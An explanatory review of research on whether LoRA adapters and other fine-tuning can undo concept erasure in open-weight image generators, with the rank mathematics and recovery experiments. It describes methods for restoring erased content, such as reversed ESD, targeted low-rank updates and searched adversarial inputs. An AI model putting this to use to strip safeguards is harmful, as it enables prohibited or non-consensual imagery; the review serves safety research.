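# Whether LoRA fine-tuning can undo safety measures in image generation models, and how the adapter's rank affects it

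## How image generators are made safe, and what a LoRA adapter is

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Some developers run the generator on their own servers and let people use it only through a website or an app. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and train it further. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples of these open-weight models. Before release, a developer may suppress the model's ability to produce certain content, such as sexual or violent images or imitations of a living painter's style.

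Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to train a model further with relatively little compute. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called the adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix it acts on.

Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter can undo the safety measures in an image generator, even when the new training pictures are harmless, although some measures are far more resistant than others. In *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of image-generator safety, Alam, Saadi and colleagues found that higher ranks tend to do more damage, but the choice of safety measure mattered more than the rank in their tests.

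### From prompt to picture

Nearly all the research on this question concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a clean picture remains. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts some of that noise.

To train the network, developers take captioned pictures and add noise to them, so they know the right answer in advance. They then adjust the weights to shrink the error, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, write as

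$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the developers added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $c$ is the prompt. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, then a decoder expands the result to full size.

A text encoder, which is a separate language model, converts each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The denoising network combines these vectors with the partly denoised image. In the older Stable Diffusion models, this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

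Words and image meet in the cross-attention layers. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give the clearest account of how these work. Each region of the image produces a vector called a query. Each word vector $c_i$ produces two more, a key and a value, through multiplication by two fixed matrices:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

A word counts more in an image region when its key closely matches the region's query, and its value is what it contributes there. With the prompt "a church in the style of Van Gogh", the painter's name can affect the sky as much as the building, while "church" mostly affects the building.

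Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 32 of these matrices, one key and one value matrix for each of its 16 cross-attention layers, according to *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026). They are an obvious target for anyone who wants to remove the model's association between a name and a look.

Cutting the link does not remove the look from the model, though. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared how different layers contribute to a picture of a car. The cross-attention layers' contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car", but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car's features either way. So a good deal of what the model can draw is stored outside the layers that read the prompt.

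### Where a safety measure can sit

A developer can act on the training data, on the finished weights, or on what goes into and comes out of the model.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the standard example of making an image generator safer by filtering its training data. Its developers removed explicit images from the collection, then trained the model for about 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of about half. The comparison is rough because training at this scale costs too much for anyone to repeat it with only the data changed. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues also point out that filtering out one kind of unwanted content can expose another.

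Some safety measures are filters outside the model, such as the safety checker in Stable Diffusion's public code, which examines the finished picture and returns a black image if it finds something unsafe. Other outside measures screen the prompt, or steer each denoising step away from unwanted content without changing the weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues note in *MACE* that such measures work when people can reach the model only through the developer's interface. Someone who has the weights can run the model without them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA makes the same point about content filters, blocklists and prompt shields in its report on open-weight models. Lasting protection for an open-weight generator can therefore come only from its training data and its weights.

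Concept erasure is the main way to make an image generator safer by changing its weights. The developer modifies a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen subject, style or kind of content, then releases the modified version, which has no separate safety component for a user to remove. In 2023, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) described their method, which replaces a layer that every prompt must pass through, as "non-removable" for users with access to the weights.

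These claims are right that a user can detach a filter but not an edited weight matrix. But a user who can run a model can also train it, and training can change the edited matrix. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, lists fine-tuning as one way people get past built-in safeguards, and notes that a developer cannot recall a model after release.

The other way described in that report is jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so that the model produces what it should not. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and relies on an input that the safety measure doesn't cover. It also works on hosted models, where the developer can respond by blocking the prompt or updating the server. Fine-tuning changes the weights, after which an ordinary prompt may be enough to produce the prohibited output.

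A defence that works against adversarial prompts can be nearly useless against fine-tuning, and vice versa. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased the style of Van Gogh with several methods and then attacked each model with adversarial prompts, which a program alters slightly until the style returns. The attack succeeded on 96% of prompts against UCE, 36% against ESD and 2% against their own method, AdvUnlearn. But when Alam and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on harmless pictures, AdvUnlearn was among the weakest methods and UCE among the strongest.

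### Eight ways to erase a concept

Erasure methods train the model further, calculate new weights directly from a formula, or combine the two. ESD is the usual reference point for the first approach, and UCE for the second.

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, turns a common trick for improving pictures against the unwanted concept. Normally the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture fits the prompt better. ESD reverses the sign. It trains a copy of the model so that, for a prompt naming the concept, the copy's noise estimate matches

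$$\epsilon(\text{no prompt}) - \eta\,[\epsilon(\text{prompt}) - \epsilon(\text{no prompt})]$$

Both estimates on the right come from the original model, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The method needs no pictures, only the concept's name.

In a small study, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that an image came from a given modern artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21 before erasure and 1.12 after it. Erasure worked less consistently on whole objects. The share of images in which a classifier recognised the object fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches. In some of the church images, ESD had removed the crosses but not the building.

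Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes a model's key and value matrices without training. It solves for new matrices that map the vector for "Van Gogh", say, to the output "art" used to produce, while leaving the outputs for a list of other names unchanged. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. Developers can suppress only a limited amount this way. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once with little loss, but at 500, the image-quality measure FID (Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better) rose from about 14 to 72.

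Eight methods recur in the fine-tuning experiments:

- ESD trains the U-Net to steer away from the concept. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits named styles; ESD-u changes the other layers and suits content that can appear without being named.
- UCE recalculates the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers.
- RECE alternates a UCE-like recalculation in cross-attention with a search for input vectors that still call up the concept, according to the short account in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).
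- SPM adds a LoRA-type adapter to the U-Net's attention layers. This makes the erasure easy to carry over to another model, as *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) notes.
- MACE recalculates the key and value matrices so that neighbouring words in the prompt no longer hint at the concept. It then trains one LoRA adapter per concept and merges them all into those same matrices.
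- SalUn picks out the U-Net weights that matter most for the concept and fine-tunes those.
- AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, and searches for adversarial prompts as it goes so that the erasure covers them too.
- STEREO is a two-stage method built to withstand adversarial prompts. Alam and colleagues class it among the methods that update the model's weights, without naming the layers.

Unlike the other methods, AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder and leaves the denoising network, the U-Net, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues chose the text encoder after trying both. With nudity as the erased concept, adversarial prompts succeeded 65% of the time when they trained the U-Net and 21% of the time when they trained the text encoder, at about the same image quality. The choice was sensible as a defense against prompts, but it means that the U-Net, which generates the image, keeps everything it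 had learned.

Most of this work used U-Net models, as Kumar and colleagues point out, while the leading open-weight generators now use transformers. Alam and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and found the same kinds of failure. Still, most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are old and small by current standards.

### What a LoRA adapter is

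Suppose an illustrator wants Stable Diffusion to draw in her own watercolour style. Fine-tuning the whole model on her pictures would change every weight and leave her with a second full copy of the model. With LoRA, she freezes the model and trains only an adapter, a set of small matrices that add to the output of some of the model's existing matrices.

She can save the adapter as a small, separate file. Anyone with the same base model can load it to get her style, then unload it to restore the original model. People can also turn its strength up or down, combine it with other adapters, or merge it permanently into the model's weights. They can share it online without including the model.

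LoRA takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, mainly because it needs less memory during training. Adam, the most common training algorithm, stores two running averages for every weight it adjusts. FLUX has 12 billion weights, so full fine-tuning needs 24 billion extra numbers for the averages alone, or about 96 gigabytes at standard 32-bit precision. LoRA needs those averages only for the adapter's own parameters, a tiny fraction of the total. The frozen model still has to fit in memory and run at every step, so LoRA reduces training time less than it reduces memory use.

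The usual justification for using such a small adapter, which Lu and colleagues give, is that the change a model needs for one specific task tends to have a low rank, so the adapter can express most of it. Their method relies on this to remove concepts. An adapter can either suppress Van Gogh's style or supply it, depending on the training pictures and the goal. If a developer ships a safety adapter as a separate file, users can leave it out as easily as a filter, so it offers protection only once it is merged into the weights.

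Adapters for image generators usually attach to the attention layers. Most of the erasure methods above make their edits there too.

### How studies score the results

People can't check every image in these experiments, so researchers rely on automatic classifiers. The most common is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. LLaVA-Guard, a model that takes both images and text as input, covers a wider range of unsafe content, including violence and weapons. Alam and colleagues used it instead of an older classifier, Q16, after other researchers had found Q16 unreliable.

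They also compared their two tools' results with human labels, which few studies do. Three annotators labelled 250 images across five categories (nudity, violence, weapons, brutality and blood), deciding each case by majority vote. The combined tools reached a macro F1 of 0.87. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases; macro F1 is the average over the categories. The tools flagged 10% of the images people considered safe and missed 11% of those they considered unsafe. They did worst on violence, missing 17%.

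Errors of this size distort the measured level of harm more than the direction of a change. If a model's true share of unsafe images rose from 10% to 30%, tools with these error rates would report a rise from about 18% to about 34%. Comparing two models with the same tool is therefore more reliable than relying on any single percentage.

Error rates also depend on the test. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues applied ESD and used NudeNet as the only detector, it flagged 134 of 4,703 images, under 3%, so it can hardly have wrongly flagged one safe picture in ten. They found that NudeNet raised too many false alarms for one of its body-part classes, and checked those images by hand. Artistic nudes and medical images are known to cause errors, which is a problem because people often fine-tune generators on such material.

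To test whether a style or object has been erased, researchers use classifiers that identify the painter or the object in the picture. A good erasure lowers the classifier's accuracy on the erased concept without changing it on others. In the ESD experiments, the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the model's cassette players before any erasure, so a low score afterwards is weak evidence that erasure worked. Even people find styles hard to tell apart. In the study of modern artists, people rated how likely it was that a given artist had made each work, and genuine works averaged 3.85 out of 5, while works by similar artists averaged 3.16.

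The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give matching text and images similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the picture's. Researchers mostly use it to check that a model still follows ordinary prompts after erasure or fine-tuning. It does not measure safety, and its values cannot be compared across papers. For unedited Stable Diffusion on everyday captions, the ESD paper reports 0.159, the AdvUnlearn paper 0.311 and the UCE paper 31.32.

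## What the rank of an adapter limits

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices to it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, give the new weight as

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ is the frozen matrix, with $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. $B$ has size $d_{out}$ by $r$ and $A$ has size $r$ by $d_{in}$, where $r$ is the rank. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The user sets the scaling factor $\alpha$ (alpha), which stays fixed. $B$ starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins.

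In a rank-1 adapter, $B$ is a single column $w$ and $A$ is a single row $a^T$. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $(a^T x)\,w$, times the multiplier $\alpha/r$. The product $a^T x$ measures how strongly some cue is present in the input, and the adapter adds $w$ to the output in proportion. In the illustrator's case, the cue might be the name of her style, and the addition might push the picture towards soft edges and pale washes. A rank-4 adapter has four such pairs of row and column for each matrix.

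The adapter has $r(d_{out} + d_{in})$ parameters per matrix. The widest attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain matrices of 1280 by 1280, or 1,638,400 weights each. An adapter on one of them has this many parameters:

| Rank | Parameters | Share of the full matrix | Multiplier if alpha stays at 16 | Multiplier if alpha equals the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,240 | 0.6% | 4 | 1 |
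| 16 | 40,960 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 81,920 | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |

The saving disappears at rank 640, where $A$ and $B$ together hold as many numbers as $W$. Few adapters have a rank near that. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) is a UK government study of how to spot adapters for child sexual abuse material without generating any images. It surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. Of those with a readable rank, 47% had rank 16, 17.5% had rank 4, 15% had rank 32, and only 7% had rank 64 or 128.

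### Rank is not strength

An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its weight update can have, but not how large the update can be. The size depends on how far $A$ and $B$ move in training and on the multiplier $\alpha/r$, so a rank-1 update can be much larger than a rank-128 update. Turning an adapter's strength up or down after training changes the update's size but not its rank.

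People often confuse the rank with the multiplier because changing the rank can also change the multiplier, as the table shows. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that developers commonly either keep alpha at a constant such as 32 or 64, or tie it to the rank by setting it to $r$ or $2r$. If alpha is constant, raising the rank from 4 to 32 also divides the multiplier by eight, so any difference in the results could come from either change.

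Hu and colleagues divided by $r$ so that people could try different ranks without retuning everything else. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued that this overcorrects, and that the right divisor is $\sqrt{r}$. The reason is easiest to see in the first step of plain gradient descent. The multiplier enters that step twice, once when the gradient reaches $B$ and again when the model multiplies $BA$ by it. The $r$ rows of $A$ together contribute an amount that grows in proportion to $r$. So the adapter's first effect on the output is proportional to

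$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 \times r = \frac{\alpha^2}{r}$$

With alpha fixed, the effect at rank 64 is a sixteenth of the effect at rank 4. If the divisor is $\sqrt{r}$, the rank cancels out.

Kalajdzievski tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 at six ranks from 4 to 2,048. With the usual multiplier, every rank ended at about the same loss, and some of the higher ones did slightly worse. With the square-root version, the loss improved as the rank rose. Tuning the learning rate at rank 4 did not close the gap, so the extra directions improved the loss in a way that larger updates alone could not. Similar results across ranks, in safety experiments as elsewhere, may therefore mean that rank doesn't matter, or only that the multiplier shrank as the rank grew.

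Researchers still disagree about whether changing alpha has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Hu and colleagues treated the two as roughly interchangeable under the Adam training algorithm. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues that the two differ because raising alpha speeds up training more stably than raising the learning rate. It also argues that setting alpha equal to $r$ leaves high-rank adapters too weak. For image models, *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the dispute by using the same settings at every rank. The differences in image quality therefore show how each rank performs under those settings, which is useful to someone with no time to tune them, but they don't show the best each rank can do.

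### How much of its rank an adapter uses

An adapter of rank 64 may use far fewer than 64 directions. To measure this, researchers split the update into rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another. The size of each piece is a singular value, $\sigma_i$. The effective rank, as *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) defines it, is

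$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If a matrix has four nonzero singular values and they are all equal, its effective rank is 4. If they are 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, its effective rank is about 2.9, although its rank is still 4. Some papers instead use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. The stable rank of the second matrix is 1.2, so figures from the two measures are not comparable.

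In image models, an adapter's effective rank can be far below its chosen rank. *T-LoRA* (2025) found this in rank-64 adapters that taught a diffusion model a new subject, especially in the cross-attention layers, where many erasure methods make their edits. Similarly, *Maximizing Capacity Utilization* found that in language models, training uses a smaller share of the rank as the rank rises. Effective rank also depends on alpha. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), rank-768 adapters on the language model RoBERTa had an effective rank below 50 when alpha was 8, and a much higher one when alpha was twice the rank.

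One explanation is that the task needs only a few directions. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, adapting its query and value matrices. The model scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. The strongest direction in a rank-8 adapter largely reappeared in a rank-64 one, but the weaker directions did not, which suggests that many of the weaker ones were noise.

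Africa and colleagues found similar evidence for image models. They trained 957 harmless Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters, at ranks 8, 16 and 32, on subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes. They then used a simple classifier to identify the subject category from the adapter's weights alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.979 using only the strongest output direction in each layer, and 0.985 with the next two directions added. Predicting the adapter's rank from the strongest direction worked about as well as chance (0.51). Recognising a subject in the weights is easier than generating good images of it, so this does not prove that one direction per layer is enough to produce the images. But the main thing an adapter learned seems to have been much the same at rank 8 as at rank 32.

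The other explanation is that LoRA training is bad at spreading its changes across the directions that the adapter's rank allows. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of a Llama 2 model on the same data. The rank-32 LoRA update had an effective rank of 12.7, while the best rank-32 approximation of the full fine-tuning update had an effective rank of 27.2. A rank-32 adapter could therefore have held a much more varied change than the one LoRA training produced.

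Neither result shows that effective rank measures how well an adapter works. *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which trained language models by reinforcement learning, found that a rank-256 adapter whose training had collapsed could have a higher effective rank than a working rank-64 adapter.

### Why a small adapter might reverse a safety edit

There is a simple argument that even a small adapter can undo concept erasure:

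1. Erasure changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + E$, where $E$ is the edit.
2. If $E$ has rank $k$, its exact reverse, $-E$, also has rank $k$.
3. An adapter of rank $k$ or more on the same matrix can equal $-E$, which restores $W$.
4. Many safety edits have a low rank, or are close to a matrix that does.

The second and third steps are linear algebra. The first step holds for concept erasure, but not for a model whose developers filtered its training data. Such a model has no earlier, unrestricted weights to restore, so an adapter has to add the missing content.

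The fourth step depends on the method. SPM has the lowest rank by design. Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, define it by the equation

$$y = Wx + (v_{reg}^T x)\,v_{sig}$$

This is the rank-1 case described above, with $v_{reg}$ as the cue and $v_{sig}$ as the response that suppresses the concept. Each erased concept adds one such term, so erasing three painters produces an edit of rank at most 3. This count applies when the strength of each term is frozen and the terms are merged into the model. SPM normally adjusts the strengths to the prompt, which a fixed change to the weights cannot do.

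MACE is less simple than it looks. Lu and colleagues used rank-1 LoRA adapters in every experiment, whether they were erasing a single object or 100 artists. But the finished model does not contain a plain sum of those adapters. To merge them, MACE solves for new matrices that reproduce all their effects at once. That calculation and the one MACE makes before training the adapters are both least-squares problems, and their solution limits the rank in a different way. Subtracting the old matrix from the solution for the first calculation gives

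$$W' - W = W\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - f_i)f_i^T\Big]M^{-1}$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of a remapped word, $g_i$ is the vector whose output that word should now produce, and $M$ is a matrix built from the word vectors involved. Each term in the sum has rank 1, and multiplying by other matrices cannot raise the rank, so the edit has rank at most $n$, the number of remapped word vectors. The same reasoning applies to the final calculation. MACE remaps vectors from many different prompts, so its edit can have a rank well above 1 even for a single concept.

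UCE solves the same kind of problem, so the same limit applies. If it erases a painter by remapping one vector, it makes a rank-1 edit to each matrix. UCE was among the most resistant methods in Alam and colleagues' tests with harmless pictures, even though the low rank of such an edit suggests it should be among the easiest to undo. Ordinary fine-tuning will not necessarily reverse an edit just because a small adapter could.

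More recent methods also build their edits from small adapters. *ACE* (2025) uses rank 4, and *DyME* (2025) uses rank 8 for each concept. ESD, SalUn and AdvUnlearn instead directly train the weights they select, without limiting the rank of the change.

An adapter can only approximate an edit whose rank is higher than its own. The closest matrix of rank $r$ to a given edit keeps the edit's $r$ largest singular values and drops the rest. For example, if an edit has singular values 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 30.25. A rank-1 matrix captures 25 of that, or 83%, while rank 2 captures 96% and rank 3 captures 99%. A low-rank adapter can therefore cancel most of an edit whose singular values fall this steeply, but not one whose singular values are nearly equal.

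*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) shows the effect of rank in a related problem, erasing a concept while keeping the model able to draw the broader category around it. The method approximates a matrix that represents the broader category. Raising the rank of the approximation from 1 to 3 increased the share of the matrix's information it kept from 89.79% to 98.01%, and the CLIP score for the broader category rose from 25.43 to 26.10.

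### Where the argument breaks down

Training will not necessarily find a reversing adapter, even when one exists. The training algorithm has no copy of $E$ and only reduces the error on a set of pictures, which many different updates can do about equally well. If the pictures are unrelated to the erased concept, the training objective does not favour the update that restores it. LoRA can also learn an update much narrower than its rank allows, as the Llama 2 comparison showed.

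On the other hand, the content can return without an exact reversal. Suppose an edit has full rank, and someone only wants the word vector $x$ for "Van Gogh" to produce its old output from one matrix. The rank-1 update

$$-\frac{(Ex)\,x^T}{\|x\|^2}$$

does this exactly. For $m$ word vectors, rank $m$ is always enough. A real prompt contains several words, and the text encoder gives each word a different vector depending on its neighbours, so the count is higher in practice. Still, the rank a user needs depends on how many inputs have to recover, and that may be far fewer than the edit affects.

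The percentages above are misleading for the same reason, since they measure how much of the edit an adapter cancels across all possible inputs. If the vector for "Van Gogh" lies along the directions that the approximation drops, an adapter could cancel 96% of the edit and still leave the concept "Van Gogh" erased from the model.

An adapter may also need only to strengthen what is left in the model, not restore what was removed. Hu and colleagues measured the size of the original matrix in one layer of GPT-3 along the directions that a rank-4 adapter had changed. It was 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions. The adapter's update measured 6.91, over 21 times the 0.32 already there, so the adapter had amplified features that the model contained but barely used. Erasure often leaves a model in a similar state, where the prompt no longer triggers features that other layers can still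 draw. This result comes from a single layer of a language model, so experiments are needed to show whether image adapters work the same way.

Finally, the adapter may change different layers from those the safety edit changed. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so an adapter on the U-Net cannot reverse the edit, though it might compensate for it later in image generation. Mismatches like this must be common. In Africa and colleagues' survey, 64% of the adapters changed both attention and feed-forward layers, 13% changed only attention layers, and about a fifth did not change attention layers. Among the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, half had also trained the text encoder.

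Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out what an adapter can achieve across several layers. In the simplest case, the model is a chain of $L$ matrices with nothing between them, and the target is a single matrix. Let $E$ now stand for the gap between the target and the chain's product. With a rank-$R$ adapter on every matrix, and under a mild technical condition, the smallest possible error is

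$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

The ranks of adapters on different matrices add up. If the gap has singular values 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, a rank-1 adapter on one matrix leaves an error of 2, rank-1 adapters on two matrices leave an error of 1, and rank-1 adapters on four leave none. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' results on GPT-3. When they adapted only the query matrices, rank 4 beat rank 1 by 70.5% to 68.8%, but when they also adapted the value matrices, rank 1 was enough. An adapter's nominal rank therefore understates what it can do when it covers dozens of layers, as image adapters usually do.

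Zeng and Lee proved that adapters with a rank of half the model's width can turn almost any transformer into any other of the same size. At a width of 1280, that rank is 640, at which LoRA no longer saves parameters. This is the worst case, in which the two models may have nothing in common. The required rank is lower when the models are more similar, and an erased model differs from its original only by the edit.

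The proof does not cover the skip connections of real transformers or the convolutional layers of a U-Net. It also shows only that suitable adapters exist, not that training will find them. In small experiments, Zeng and Lee found that ordinary training matched their best possible adapters for linear networks. For nonlinear networks, training did better at low ranks than the adapters they had constructed for the proof. If the result carries over to image generators, a large enough adapter can restore the original model after any edit to its weights, so a developer can only try to make such an adapter harder to find through training.

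## Suppressed, erased or never learned: what deliberate fine-tuning brings back

For most erased concepts, an adapter that restores them exists. Someone still has to find it by training, and how long that takes should depend on what the safety measure did to the model. Suppose a generator no longer paints like Van Gogh when a prompt asks for it. There are three possibilities:

- The style is suppressed. The weights that can draw it are still in the model, but the prompt no longer triggers them.
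- The style is gone from the weights, so no input of any kind produces it.
- The model never learned the style, because its developers left Van Gogh's paintings out of the training data.

Comparing an erased model with one that never learned the style can show whether the style is gone or only suppressed. Let $T_{new}$ be the number of training steps that teach the style to the model that never learned it, and $T_{erased}$ the number that bring it back in the erased model. The ratio $T_{erased}/T_{new}$ should be about 1 if the style is gone, and far below 1 if it is only suppressed, since training then only has to reconnect the prompt to something the model can already draw.

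It also matters whether the model recovers things that the fine-tuning data did not contain. Suppose someone fine-tunes an erased model on Van Gogh's portraits alone, and it starts painting his cypresses and night skies again. Those were not in the training pictures, so the model's knowledge of them must have survived the erasure. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used a similar test on language models, fine-tuning them on paragraphs about an erased topic that left out the answers to the test questions. If a model could answer the questions afterwards, the information had been suppressed rather than removed.

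Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because a model that relearns slowly has not necessarily lost anything. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) taught a network an artificial grammar, trained it to stop using some of the rules, then taught it the full grammar again. Longer suppression made relearning slower. For the simplest level of rules, relearning took longer than teaching a fresh network, because training first had to undo the suppression. $T_{erased}/T_{new}$ can therefore exceed 1.

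### How much of an erased object comes back

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to determine whether erasure methods remove a concept from an image model or only suppress it. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE had erased a concept, and fine-tuned them to bring it back. The concepts were ten everyday objects, such as chain saws and French horns, and five painters' styles.

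They used two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of them LoRA. DreamBooth, a popular method, teaches a generator one subject from a few pictures and links it to a made-up word. The other method reversed ESD, training the model towards the concept instead of away from it. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
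|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD had erased the objects almost completely, and running it backwards fully restored them. In a timing test on one object, the cassette player, both kinds of fine-tuning took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

Results for individual classes varied widely around the averages. In the UCE models, reversed ESD brought French horns back to 99%, but it brought tench, a kind of fish, back to only 4.5%, compared with 68% for tench in the original model. UCE had barely erased golf balls (68.5%), and DreamBooth then lowered the figure to 15%. This may be because DreamBooth ties a few specific pictures to a new word, which can narrow what the model draws.

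The style results are weaker evidence. Liu and Zhang measured style by the CLIP similarity between the picture and a description of the style. In the ESD models, the average fell from 0.219 to 0.093 with erasure and returned to 0.217 with reversed ESD. These values are plausible, but after DreamBooth the average reached 0.666, and the score for Caravaggio reached 0.971. Scores that high are implausible for a measure on which the original model averages 0.219, so they show at best the direction of the change.

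Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. That may well be right, but their experiment cannot establish it, because it included no comparison with a model that had never learned the concepts. DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects, so it should work whether or not any of the erased concept remains. For Reversed ESD, the equation for the training target seems to use the original model's noise estimates, while the discussion of the results refers to the erased model's. If the target came from the original model, some of the recovered content was copied from it.

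### A model that had never seen a painting

The closest thing to the missing control is *Opt-In Art* (2024), in which Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues trained an image generator from scratch on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out art. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand, 71 contained some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures, and none contained a painting. They used a text encoder trained only on text, so it could not bring in any visual knowledge of art.

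They then trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, and compared the results with those of the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they estimate was trained on more than 191 million artworks. In a study with 42 participants, the two matched the artists' styles about equally well. Participants also preferred the photograph-trained model with its adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, by 76% to 24%.

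The adapters did not need a high rank for this. On a task of restyling existing pictures, the average style score (higher is better) was 0.29 at rank 1 and 0.21 at rank 64. The rank-64 adapters kept more of the original scene.

If a model that has never seen a painting can learn a style from a few dozen of them, then the common inference that a style survived erasure because fine-tuning brought it back is unsound. A model that produces Van Gogh's style again after fine-tuning might have learned it afresh.

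The two models did differ without fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues searched for an input vector that would make each one imitate Van Gogh's style. They found one for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not for the model trained on photographs. A technique that copies the style of a reference picture without any training scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on the other model. Tests that leave the weights unchanged are therefore better for finding out what a model still contains. Fine-tuning is useful for the more practical question of whether a user can get the content back.

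### Looking for what is left without training

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran tests of the first kind on seven erasure methods. They distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", in which the model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from "destruction-based removal", in which it becomes unlikely to draw the concept. These correspond to suppression and removal.

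The seven methods were UCE, RECE, STEREO, the two variants of ESD, gradient ascent and the task-vector method. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at generating the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to get better at generating the concept, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The concepts were ten objects and three painting styles. In one test, the researchers searched for an input that brought the concept back. In another, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. The last column shows how well each model could still generate other things. The other columns show the share of images in which a classifier found the concept.

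| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

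All seven methods appear to work when the prompt is ordinary. With the search, however, most images from UCE, ESD-x and RECE contained the concept, so those methods had left it in the weights. This is much stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after fine-tuning is, because the search didn't change the weights and the same kind of search had failed on the model trained without paintings.

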